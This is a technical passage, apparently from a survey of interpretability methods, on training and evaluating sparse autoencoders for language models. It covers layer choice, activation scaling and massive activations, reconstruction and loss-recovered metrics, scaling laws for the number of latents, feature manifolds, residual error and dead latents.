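Gao and colleagues also compared SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 32 across the layers of GPT-2 Small, and no layer was best on every measure. Latents at earlier layers were easier to describe as simple token patterns. Latents at later layers were better at picking out known properties of the text, such as sentiment, and removing one changed fewer of the model's output scores. SAEs on early layers had lower reconstruction error but took noticeably more training tokens to converge. The last layer gave qualitatively worse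 results than layer 8 in early tests, so they used layer 8 from then on.

Error doesn't rise with depth in every model. *Less is Enough*, a 2026 paper on generating training data, reports SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and layer 8 had the highest reconstruction loss. The paper uses layer 16, partly because layer 24 did worse on its target tasks, with a gap of 3.46% on detecting toxic text. For a new model, training small SAEs at a few depths is a better way to choose a layer than copying the relative depth used in another model.

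### GPT-2 Small, layer by layer

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released one SAE for each layer. Each has about 25,000 latents (an expansion factor of 32). Bloom trained them all on 300 million tokens with the same L1 coefficient. The last column of the table is the model's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The unmodified model's loss is about 3.3.

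| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Latents alive | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.61 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.29 | 100% | 3.45 |
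| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 |

As depth increases up to layer 9, the SAEs use more latents per token (L0) but explain less of the variance. The shared L1 coefficient accounts for at least part of the rise in L0, so the rise alone doesn't show that deeper layers contain more features. Residual-stream vectors get longer with depth. When the activations double in length, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same coefficient gives a sparsity penalty half as large relative to the error. This relatively weaker penalty also leaves fewer latents dead.

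Weaker pressure to be sparse can't explain the fall in explained variance, because it should improve an SAE's reconstruction. Gao and colleagues kept k fixed and also found that error in GPT-2 Small grew with depth until the last two layers. Deeper activations in this model seem harder to reconstruct.

The loss column follows a different pattern from explained variance. The layer-3 SAE explains 97% of the variance and the layer-9 SAE 92%, but the layer-3 SAE damages the model's predictions slightly more. The layer-11 SAE explains more variance than those at layers 7 to 10 but damages predictions the most. Gao and colleagues also found that reconstruction error fell at the end of the network while the effect on predictions kept getting worse.

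### Centring and scaling

Most training pipelines change the activations before the SAE receives them, first by removing what is common to all tokens. The average activation is usually far from zero, so without a correction the SAE would need latents that are always on to reproduce it. The decoder offset can learn this average. Bloom starts the offset at the geometric median of a sample of activations, as do Gao and colleagues. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the sampled activations, and outliers affect it less than they affect the mean. Others subtract the training set's mean vector in advance. Neither choice changes how explained variance is calculated, because the formula already measures spread around the mean.

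Gao and colleagues also subtract a different mean. They average each vector's d coordinates and subtract that average from every coordinate, as GPT-2's layer normalisation does.

The second step is scaling, and there are two common ways to do it. One is to multiply every activation by the same constant c. Templeton and colleagues choose c so that the average squared length is d, and Lieberum and colleagues so that it is 1. With decoder directions of length 1, the ReLU loss on the scaled activations is

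$$\lVert cx - c\hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c\,z_i = c^2 \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c} \sum_i z_i \Big)$$

Scaling by c is therefore the same as keeping the raw activations and dividing λ by c. For JumpReLU, scaling by c is the same as dividing λ by c², because its L0 penalty doesn't grow with the activations. Lieberum and colleagues found that the lengths of raw activations varied by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a λ that worked at one would not have worked at another. Scaling fixes this without changing explained variance. After training, Lieberum and colleagues build the constant into the SAE's weights so that users can feed it raw activations.

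The other way is to divide each vector by its own length, as Gao and colleagues do. This changes what the SAE is trained to do. The error for a token becomes

$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

so a long vector counts no more than a short one. The argument for it is that attention and MLP layers rescale the residual stream at their input anyway, so they mostly use its direction. The drawback is that the SAE no longer represents the length, and anyone putting the reconstruction back into the residual stream has to restore it.

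### First tokens and other outliers

The two kinds of scaling can give different results because activations vary in length. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the vector at the first token position was more than ten times as long as the others, except at the earliest layers and the last. In a text of 64 tokens, the length they used, a first vector exactly ten times as long as the rest would have 100 times their squared length, or 100/163 (61%) of the total. This one position could dominate the loss if every vector were scaled by the same constant, whereas scaling each vector to length 1 would reduce its share of the total squared length to 1/64.

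These outliers are called massive activations, very large values in a few coordinates at a few positions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found them in LLaMA2-7B whether or not the text began with a BOS token, which marks the start of a sequence. They occur almost only at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops and newlines. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to attention. The first token has no earlier token to attend to, so an attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt and pushes it towards a direction that triggers the large values. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves, so they are pushed towards the same direction. Attention heads at later positions then put their surplus attention on these tokens.

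The model depends on these activations, but they carry little information about the text, so many researchers leave them out of SAE training. Lieberum and colleagues discard the activations at BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. This suits Gemma 2 well, because *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports massive activations in the 2B and 9B models only when the text starts with BOS. Removing BOS from the text itself would be a mistake, because Gemma's predictions are worse without it.

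Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what happens when the outliers stay in. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of ten models. In those layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). If w is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into two parts:

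$$1 - \text{EV} = w\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Here U is the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, along PC1 or in all other directions. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the second is multiplied by 1 − w. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The unexplained share of the total variance was therefore about 890 times smaller than the unexplained share outside PC1.

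Their training texts were at most 128 tokens long, so first tokens were more common than in long documents. That probably makes the effect larger than in some other setups. But first tokens aren't the only cause. Leaving out the first position reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%.

The outliers also use up latents. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on a massive-activation token pointed at least partly along PC1. Many combinations of latents can add up to PC1, and each training run found a different one. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one hurt the model, the latents that made up these combinations ranked highest. In the five worst-affected models, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second run.

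To fix this, they subtract the PC1 component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This lowered the error outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, an extreme case, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. It also reduced the damage the SAEs did to the models' predictions by up to 44%.

Most older public suites avoid the problem by normalising or filtering activations. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the median error outside PC1 was 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. However, the Qwen-Scope team had removed activations with extremely large norms during training. When Delisle and Tan did the same in testing, dropping about 0.8% of activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03. One of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs had a ratio of 1.03 on normalised activations and 10.9 on raw ones. Researchers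 who report explained variance should therefore also state how they scaled the activations and which tokens they left out.

### Squared error and the model's predictions

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. It depends on the scale of the activations, and explained variance removes that dependence by dividing the MSE by their variance. Both measures treat errors of the same size as equal whatever their direction, but such errors can affect a language model differently. Suppose the activation is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. The reconstructions (9, 1) and (10, 0) both have a squared error of 1, but only (10, 0) loses the information that later layers use.

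Gao and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed first-token vectors with unusually low relative error. Yet at the layers where these vectors are very long, replacing them with their reconstructions hurt predictions more than it did at other positions. Their explanation is that the long component mainly helps attention at later tokens, so a small relative error at the first token can disturb predictions for the rest of the text.

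MSE is a reasonable guide for comparing similar SAEs at one site, but a poor one for comparing across layers, models or designs. When Gao and colleagues varied only the width, keeping the layer, design and sparsity fixed, the damage to the model's predictions fell with MSE, following a clean power law.

For the effect on predictions, researchers report either the rise in cross-entropy (CE) or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones and is zero if they are identical. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula for loss recovered:

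$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The clean loss is that of the unmodified model.

### How 98.2% can mean a tenth of the compute

Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss by this formula. They put that figure in a footnote and argued for instead measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the loss GPT-4 has when the reconstruction is inserted. This was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

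Both numbers describe the same rise in loss. The first looks good because zeroing the residual stream makes a model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. Later layers then receive no information about the text, and their input is unlike anything they received in training.

The Gemma-7B figures from Rajamanoharan and colleagues show how much replacing the activations with zeros widens the scale. At layer 20, the loss is 2.54 normally and 19.59 with the activations zeroed. A model that ignored the text and gave each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln(256,000), or 12.45, and would score 42%. Each percentage point corresponds to 0.17 of loss, so a score of 98.2% would mean a rise of 0.31.

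The compute comparison is stricter than loss recovered, because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of what GPT-4 represents. The figure is also hard for outsiders to reproduce, because they would need to know how loss depends on compute for that model family.

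A milder baseline replaces the activation with an average one. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mean of each batch, on the grounds that zeros push the network outside its normal range and exaggerate the effect of the ablation. A milder baseline gives the same SAE a lower score. If the baseline raised the loss by 5 instead of 17.05, the Gemma SAE that raised it by 0.251 would score 95.0% instead of 98.5%. Scores from the two baselines aren't comparable, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still uses zeros.

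Loss recovered also separates SAEs poorly. Six of the Pythia-160M SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens scored between 0.956 and 0.970. The same six ranged from 0.737 to 0.967 (1 is best) on a test of whether general latents keep firing where more specific ones take over. Publishing the raw rise in loss along with the clean and baseline losses lets readers calculate loss recovered.

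A small rise in the model's loss when an SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations is only weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. These SAEs came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them.

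### Training through the model

If effects on predictions matter, one option is to train on them directly. End-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024, inserts the reconstruction into the language model, runs the remaining layers and adjusts the SAE to bring the output closer to the original. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the loss in its simplest form as

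$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y)$$

where y holds the model's normal next-token probabilities and ŷ those it produces with the reconstruction.

With only this loss, the SAE could produce the right predictions from a vector that looks little like x, and its latents would no longer describe the activation. Practical versions therefore add MSE. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that each step of end-to-end training takes about four times the computation of ordinary training, because the model has to run with and without the SAE and then pass gradients back. Ordinary training can also stop the language model at the layer of interest, which saves about half the computation at a middle layer, and several SAEs can share the same activations. For six SAEs at a middle layer, running the model for end-to-end training can therefore take up to 4 ×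 2 × 6 = 48 times as much computation.

Karvonen trained SAEs on 500 million tokens with MSE and switched to a mixture of MSE and KL divergence for the last 25 million. On every batch, he rescaled the KL term to be as large as the MSE term, so that the sparsity penalty kept its relative weight. The final stage closed 20% to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original model and the model with the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents, SAEs trained this way matched or beat those trained fully end-to-end at k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. They did worse at k = 20, where the final stage had not converged.

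The error that this final stage removes seems to be simple. Karvonen got more than half of the benefit with a rank-2 adapter, which changes each of the SAE's weight matrices using only two pairs of vectors. Small corrections applied after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit, and they helped very little when added to an SAE that had already gone through the final stage.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark do the opposite and adapt the language model to a fixed SAE, using similar small changes to the model's weights. This also improves predictions, but the SAE then applies to a slightly different model from the one under study. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a fine-tuning test that trains only the SAE's decoder, on about 20 million tokens. Because the model and the encoder are unchanged, the same latents fire on the same text, and only their contribution to the reconstruction changes.

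Improving predictions did not reliably improve the latents. In Karvonen's tests, fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at detecting known concepts with single latents but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several of these tests than SAEs with similar cross-entropy. Karvonen suspects this is partly because end-to-end training can't shuffle activations from different texts, so each batch contains many related tokens. However, increasing the batch from 2 to 32 sequences during fine-tuning made little difference.

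## How reconstruction improves with the number of latents

An SAE with more latents reconstructs better when the layer, sparsity and activation preprocessing are the same. Each doubling of the number of latents improves reconstruction less than the one before, and part of the error hardly changes with width.

### Total latents and active latents

People use "capacity" for both the width n, which is the total number of directions the SAE has, and k (or L0), which is the number it uses on one token. Raising k lets the SAE add up more directions per token. Raising n with k fixed gives it more directions to choose from, so the best available fit is closer.

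In the earlier two-number example, with x = (2, 3) and k = 1, the best latent was C, with direction (0.6, 0.8), and the squared error was 0.04. Suppose the SAE gains a fifth latent with direction (0.55, 0.835). Its score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.835 × 3 = 3.605, slightly higher than C's 3.6, so it replaces C and the reconstruction becomes (1.98, 3.01). The squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.0004, still with only one active latent.

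A wider SAE also takes more bits to specify which latents are active on each token. Identifying one latent takes 14 bits when there are 16,384 to choose from and 17 bits when there are 131,072, so with 32 active latents the wider SAE uses 96 more bits per token. Gao and colleagues call this a looser information bottleneck and conclude that comparing errors across widths isn't quite fair, since a wide SAE can reach a low error more easily.

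### A formula for the error

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 until the error converged, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

L is the normalised error, so explained variance is 1 − L. The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The formula applies to fully trained SAEs, and a separate curve describes how error changes with compute.

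For a fixed k, the first term is a power law in n and the second is a constant. At k = 32, ln k is 3.47, and the formula becomes

$$L(n, 32) = 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

Increasing the number of latents eightfold, from 16,384 to 131,072, lowers the first term from 0.308 to 0.220 and the total from 0.51 to 0.42, so explained variance rises from 49% to 58%. Each doubling reduces the first term by about 11% and leaves the second unchanged. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents.

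The same calculation for other values of k gives the following errors.

| Latents | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Second term alone | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Cut in first term per doubling of width | 11% | 12% | 14% |

The last row follows from γ being negative, which means extra width helps more when more latents are active. One explanation is that doubling the width multiplies the number of possible sets of active latents by about 2^k, so an SAE with k = 64 gains far more sets than one with k = 32.

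According to the formula, doubling k from 32 to 64 with 131,072 latents lowers the error to 0.37, the same error as quadrupling the width to 524,288 latents and leaving k at 32. But doubling k also doubles the number of latents someone has to read to understand a token.

The formula holds only while k is much smaller than d. As k approaches d, reconstruction becomes trivial, as it is for PCA with all its directions. The formula misses this because it doesn't include d and its second term never reaches zero. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, Gao and colleagues found that many latents fired on a large share of tokens once k reached about 256, and especially at k = 512. They compare this to PCA, which uses the same few directions for every token. At k = 512 the error also depended much less on width, presumably because an SAE that keeps reusing the same few hundred latents gains little from additional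 ones.

More recent SAEs for an open model show the same diminishing returns. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained BatchTopK SAEs at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B for 1.28 billion tokens, with an average of 32 active latents.

| Latents | Explained variance | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 65.3% | |
| 32k | 68.1% | 2.8 |
| 64k | 70.3% | 2.2 |
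| 128k | 72.0% | 1.7 |

The law fitted to the Llama results, which has an extra term for the amount of data, extrapolates to a ceiling of 76%. The measured gain from each doubling in width closed 26% to 29% of the remaining distance to that ceiling, whereas a doubling in the GPT-4 formula removes only 11% of the reducible error. The Llama widths span only a factor of eight, and over so short a range a low ceiling approached quickly fits about as well as a high one approached slowly, so the difference may have little to do with the two models.

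### Why part of the error seems fixed

The formula fitted the data substantially better with the second term, a constant, than without it. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need this term, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct any activation. A language model's loss does have a floor, since text can't be predicted perfectly.

They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that extra latents quickly reduce the error on well-structured components but barely reduce it on noise. To measure how slowly the error falls on noise, they trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 numbers, the same length as GPT-2 Small's activations. The error fell as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for the real activations. Doubling the number of latents removed less than 3% of the error on noise and about 16% of the error on GPT-2 Small.

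A component that shrinks by 3% per doubling looks almost constant over any range of widths that researchers can feasibly train, so "irreducible" describes the error's behavior over the fitted range rather than a strict limit. Still, at k = 32 the second term accounts for nearly half of the predicted error at 131,072 latents and two-thirds of it at 16 million. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 can't be used to check whether the formula holds at that width, because Gao and colleagues didn't have the compute to train it to convergence.

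### Why a fixed expansion factor doesn't fix the quality

Researchers often set the width as a multiple of d, such as 8 or 32, but the same multiple can give different errors, even within one model. With 32k latents (an expansion factor of 8) and k = 32 throughout, Koriagin and colleagues got an explained variance of 71.3% at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, 68.1% at layer 15 and 69.7% at layer 25.

The benefit of extra width varies between layers too. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) refitted it at each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope. The width exponent differed from layer to layer, and measurements of the shape of the activations predicted the differences better than depth did.

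One of these measurements is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which an activation can vary within a small neighbourhood. A layer can have a d of 2,304 and a much lower intrinsic dimension. Zaher and colleagues expected width to help less where intrinsic dimension is high, because an SAE needs more latents to cover the directions of variation. In a separate experiment, they varied intrinsic dimension and curvature independently across 150 synthetic datasets and found that intrinsic dimension governed how fast the error fell with width. The exponents for the real layers are rougher estimates, because Gemma Scope has only two widths at most layers, which is too few to estimate a floor. Leaving out a floor that exists makes the exponent look smaller than it is.

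Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on models of several sizes that shared GPT-4's design. The larger the model, the more latents the SAE needed to reach the same reconstruction error, and the more slowly the error fell as the number of latents grew.

Because the reducible error falls more slowly with the number of latents n in larger models, no fixed multiple of the width makes up the difference. If the error falls as n^−0.20 in a small model and as n^−0.16 in a large one, halving it takes 32 times as many latents in the small model and 76 times as many in the large one, and the gap widens with every further halving.

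Smaller open models show the same pattern. Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs with 32k latents and k = 32 explained 79.6% of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B but only 74.3% in Qwen3-8B, at comparable layers near the middle. Both SAEs had the same width, but the larger model's residual stream has twice as many dimensions (4,096 rather than 2,048), so its SAE had half the expansion factor. Doubling the width of the Qwen3-8B SAE would equalise the expansion factors. If this added 2 or 3 percentage points, as doubling did in Llama at similar widths, the SAE would explain about 77% of the variance, still less than in the smaller model. This is only an estimate, since the Qwen experiment used a single width.

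Anthropic's choice of width for Claude 3 Sonnet is also hard to copy. Templeton and colleagues published the numbers of latents (1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432) but not the model's size, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the exact expansion factors. If d were 8,192, the factors would be 128, 512 and 4,096, and if it were 16,384, they would be half that. Either way, all three would exceed the factors of 8 to 32 that are common for open models of similar design.

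### Which concepts get a latent

To find out what the extra latents respond to, Templeton and colleagues checked whether particular concepts had dedicated latents. They gave Claude a short prompt for each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the prompt's last token. Claude then explained each latent based on the text that activated it, and a human judged whether the explanation was specific to the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists would not count as a latent for Feynman.

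Larger SAEs covered more concepts, but even the largest missed many. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents in the 34-million-latent SAE for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether an SAE had a latent for a concept depended largely on how often the concept was mentioned. The researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Chemical elements that were mentioned often almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones usually didn't. The frequency needed for a latent was roughly the same in all four categories, and it was lower for larger SAEs.

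In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The three SAEs had roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million alive latents, so in the largest one this frequency was about once in 12 million tokens. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but because most of them were dead, the frequency needed for a 50% chance was only about 11 times lower.

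When the researchers adjusted for the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly overlapped. If the trend continues, an SAE would need about a billion alive latents to learn a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The researchers suggest that this may be related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a list appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. If an SAE learned the n most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/n.

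The count of names is crude because a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The effect of a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data also can't be separated from that of its frequency in Claude's, since the two datasets were very similar. Claude may represent rare concepts less clearly, in which case a wider SAE alone wouldn't find them as easily as the trend suggests. However, the reconstruction may still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

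### Latents spent on curved features

The frequency results suggest that each new latent represents the next most common feature. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this idea mathematically and look for conditions under which it fails.

In their model, feature i is present with probability p_i, and L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains on it when the SAE devotes n_i latents to it. Training divides N latents among the features to minimise

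$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The loss splits up this way only if each latent serves a single feature and different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Real SAEs violate both assumptions, but Michaud and colleagues make them to keep the problem solvable.

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough to reconstruct it. The best use of N latents is then to assign one to each of the N most common features. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+a), the reducible loss falls as N^−a, the kind of power law that SAEs show in practice.

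Some features may need more than one direction. A model could represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues call a feature whose values form a curve or surface a feature manifold. Four latents can reconstruct any point on a circle, one for each end of the two axes, since latents can't have negative activations. But a point midway between two axes needs two latents at 0.71 each, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 1.41, compared with 1 for a single latent pointing at it. An SAE can therefore keep lowering its loss by adding latents around the circle, each covering a narrower arc. When the researchers trained ReLU SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

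Latents used this way aren't available for rarer features. Suppose the loss on a common manifold falls as n^−b when n latents cover it. One more latent there reduces the loss by an amount proportional to n^−(1+b). A latent for the next undiscovered feature, number i, reduces it by an amount proportional to i^−(1+a). The best allocation keeps these two gains equal, so i grows in proportion to

$$n^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

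If b is larger than a, the SAE keeps discovering features at a steady rate as it grows. If b is smaller than a, a growing share of the latents goes to the manifold, and the fraction that find new features shrinks towards zero. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In one of the paper's simulations, where every other feature was a simple direction, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

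Whether real SAEs are in this situation depends on a and b, which Michaud and colleagues do not know. To estimate a, they looked at how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. Firing frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, which they take to suggest that a is between about 0.5 and 0.7. In their model, however, that exponent equals −(1 + a), so the same measurements would imply that a is negative and that these SAEs are not in this situation. Both interpretations are uncertain, because a latent's firing frequency may differ from the frequency of any feature in the model.

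The value of b depends on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss fell slowly, with b about 0.05, and on higher-dimensional spheres it kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. All the points on such a surface are equally far from the centre, which is unrealistic because features in a language model also vary in strength. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the pathological case.

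Michaud and colleagues also looked for densely packed latents in SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents packed closely along a curve should have decoder directions that nearly coincide with their neighbours', but few latents had such directions. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the 262k-latent SAE they examined further, all of those neighbours were dead. This makes dense packing around circles unlikely, at least in these SAEs. It is weaker evidence about higher-dimensional surfaces, where thousands of latents can spread out without being so close together, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

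The strength of the sparsity penalty may matter as much as shape. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested SAEs on small networks trained to tell whether groups of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. The SAEs ranged from half to 16 times the size of the network's 64-neuron hidden layer. With an L1 penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features found levelled off as the SAEs grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising at every width tested, because the SAEs were splitting single features into finer pieces. A rising count therefore doesn't by itself show that a wider SAE is finding more of what a model represents.

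### What wider SAEs still miss

If an SAE's error consisted only of rare features without latents, adding latents would eventually remove it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this by studying the error vector x − x̂. Suppose an SAE has no latent for a feature with direction v, and v is nearly perpendicular to the other active features. The error will then contain roughly (v · x)v, which is a linear function of x. So if the SAE were missing ordinary features, we would expect a large part of the error to be linear in x.

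They fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error for SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. On held-out activations, the map explained about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. They call the rest the nonlinear error.

Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the linear part of the error was smaller in wider SAEs, as expected if they capture features that narrower ones miss. But at the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear part stayed at about the same share of the activations' variance as width increased. It fell somewhat with width at the other layers tested, although there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. Raising L0, the number of latents used per token, reduced the nonlinear part, including at the middle layers.

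The nonlinear error might still contain features that the SAEs failed to learn for some other reason. To check, Engels and colleagues took an SAE with 16k latents whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The SAE trained on the nonlinear half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear half, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear half contains fewer ordinary features, but they don't show that it contains none.

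A better encoder did not remove the nonlinear error either. The researchers kept each SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with a slower search for a good combination of the same number of latents. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions, since adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

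Wider SAEs also tend to have high error on the same tokens as narrower ones. A narrow SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicted much of the variation in a wider SAE's error, though less well as the difference in width grew. Someone deciding whether to train a wider SAE can therefore use a narrow one to find the texts that the wider one will probably still reconstruct poorly.

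Curvature is one possible source of the remaining error. A sum of a few fixed directions can only approximate a curved surface, and in the synthetic experiment by Zaher and colleagues, curvature governed the error left at the largest width they trained. A few layers of Gemma 2 have SAEs of three or more widths, enough to estimate an error floor for each layer. Intrinsic dimension and curvature correctly predicted the order of these floors. This result covers few layers and is also compatible with Gao and colleagues' explanation, since activations could be both curved and noisy.

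## Latents that never fire

If some of an SAE's latents never fire, its usable size is smaller than its width. These dead latents add nothing to the reconstruction, but they still use compute because the encoder calculates every latent's score on every token.

Dead latents were a serious obstacle to training wide SAEs in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues used the same threshold and found up to 90% dead latents, with much worse reconstruction, when they trained without any remedy. With two remedies, only 7% of the latents were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, which left more than 15 million usable. Templeton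 and colleagues' largest SAE had about 12 million usable latents, although it was twice as wide. The two SAEs also differed in design and language model, so the remedies may not account for the whole difference.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

The reconstruction loss changes a latent's weights only through tokens on which the latent fires. Let w be the latent's encoder direction, v its decoder direction and z its activation. Leaving out the offsets, the gradients of the squared error on one token are

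$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = -2z\,(x-\hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} -2\,\big(v\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)\,x & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z = 0 \end{cases}$$

When a latent's activation is zero, the gradients of its encoder and decoder weights are also zero. If that happens on every token, the weights never change. A sparsity penalty doesn't help, because it only pushes activations down.

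*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a latent may never fire. Its score may be negative on every token, so ReLU always sets it to zero. In a TopK SAE, its scores may also be positive but never among the k largest. Either way, the latent can recover only if other weights change. In experiments on artificial data, latents with positive scores recovered once higher-scoring latents became less active. Latents with negative scores recovered as the decoder offset changed, but stayed dead when the researchers froze it.

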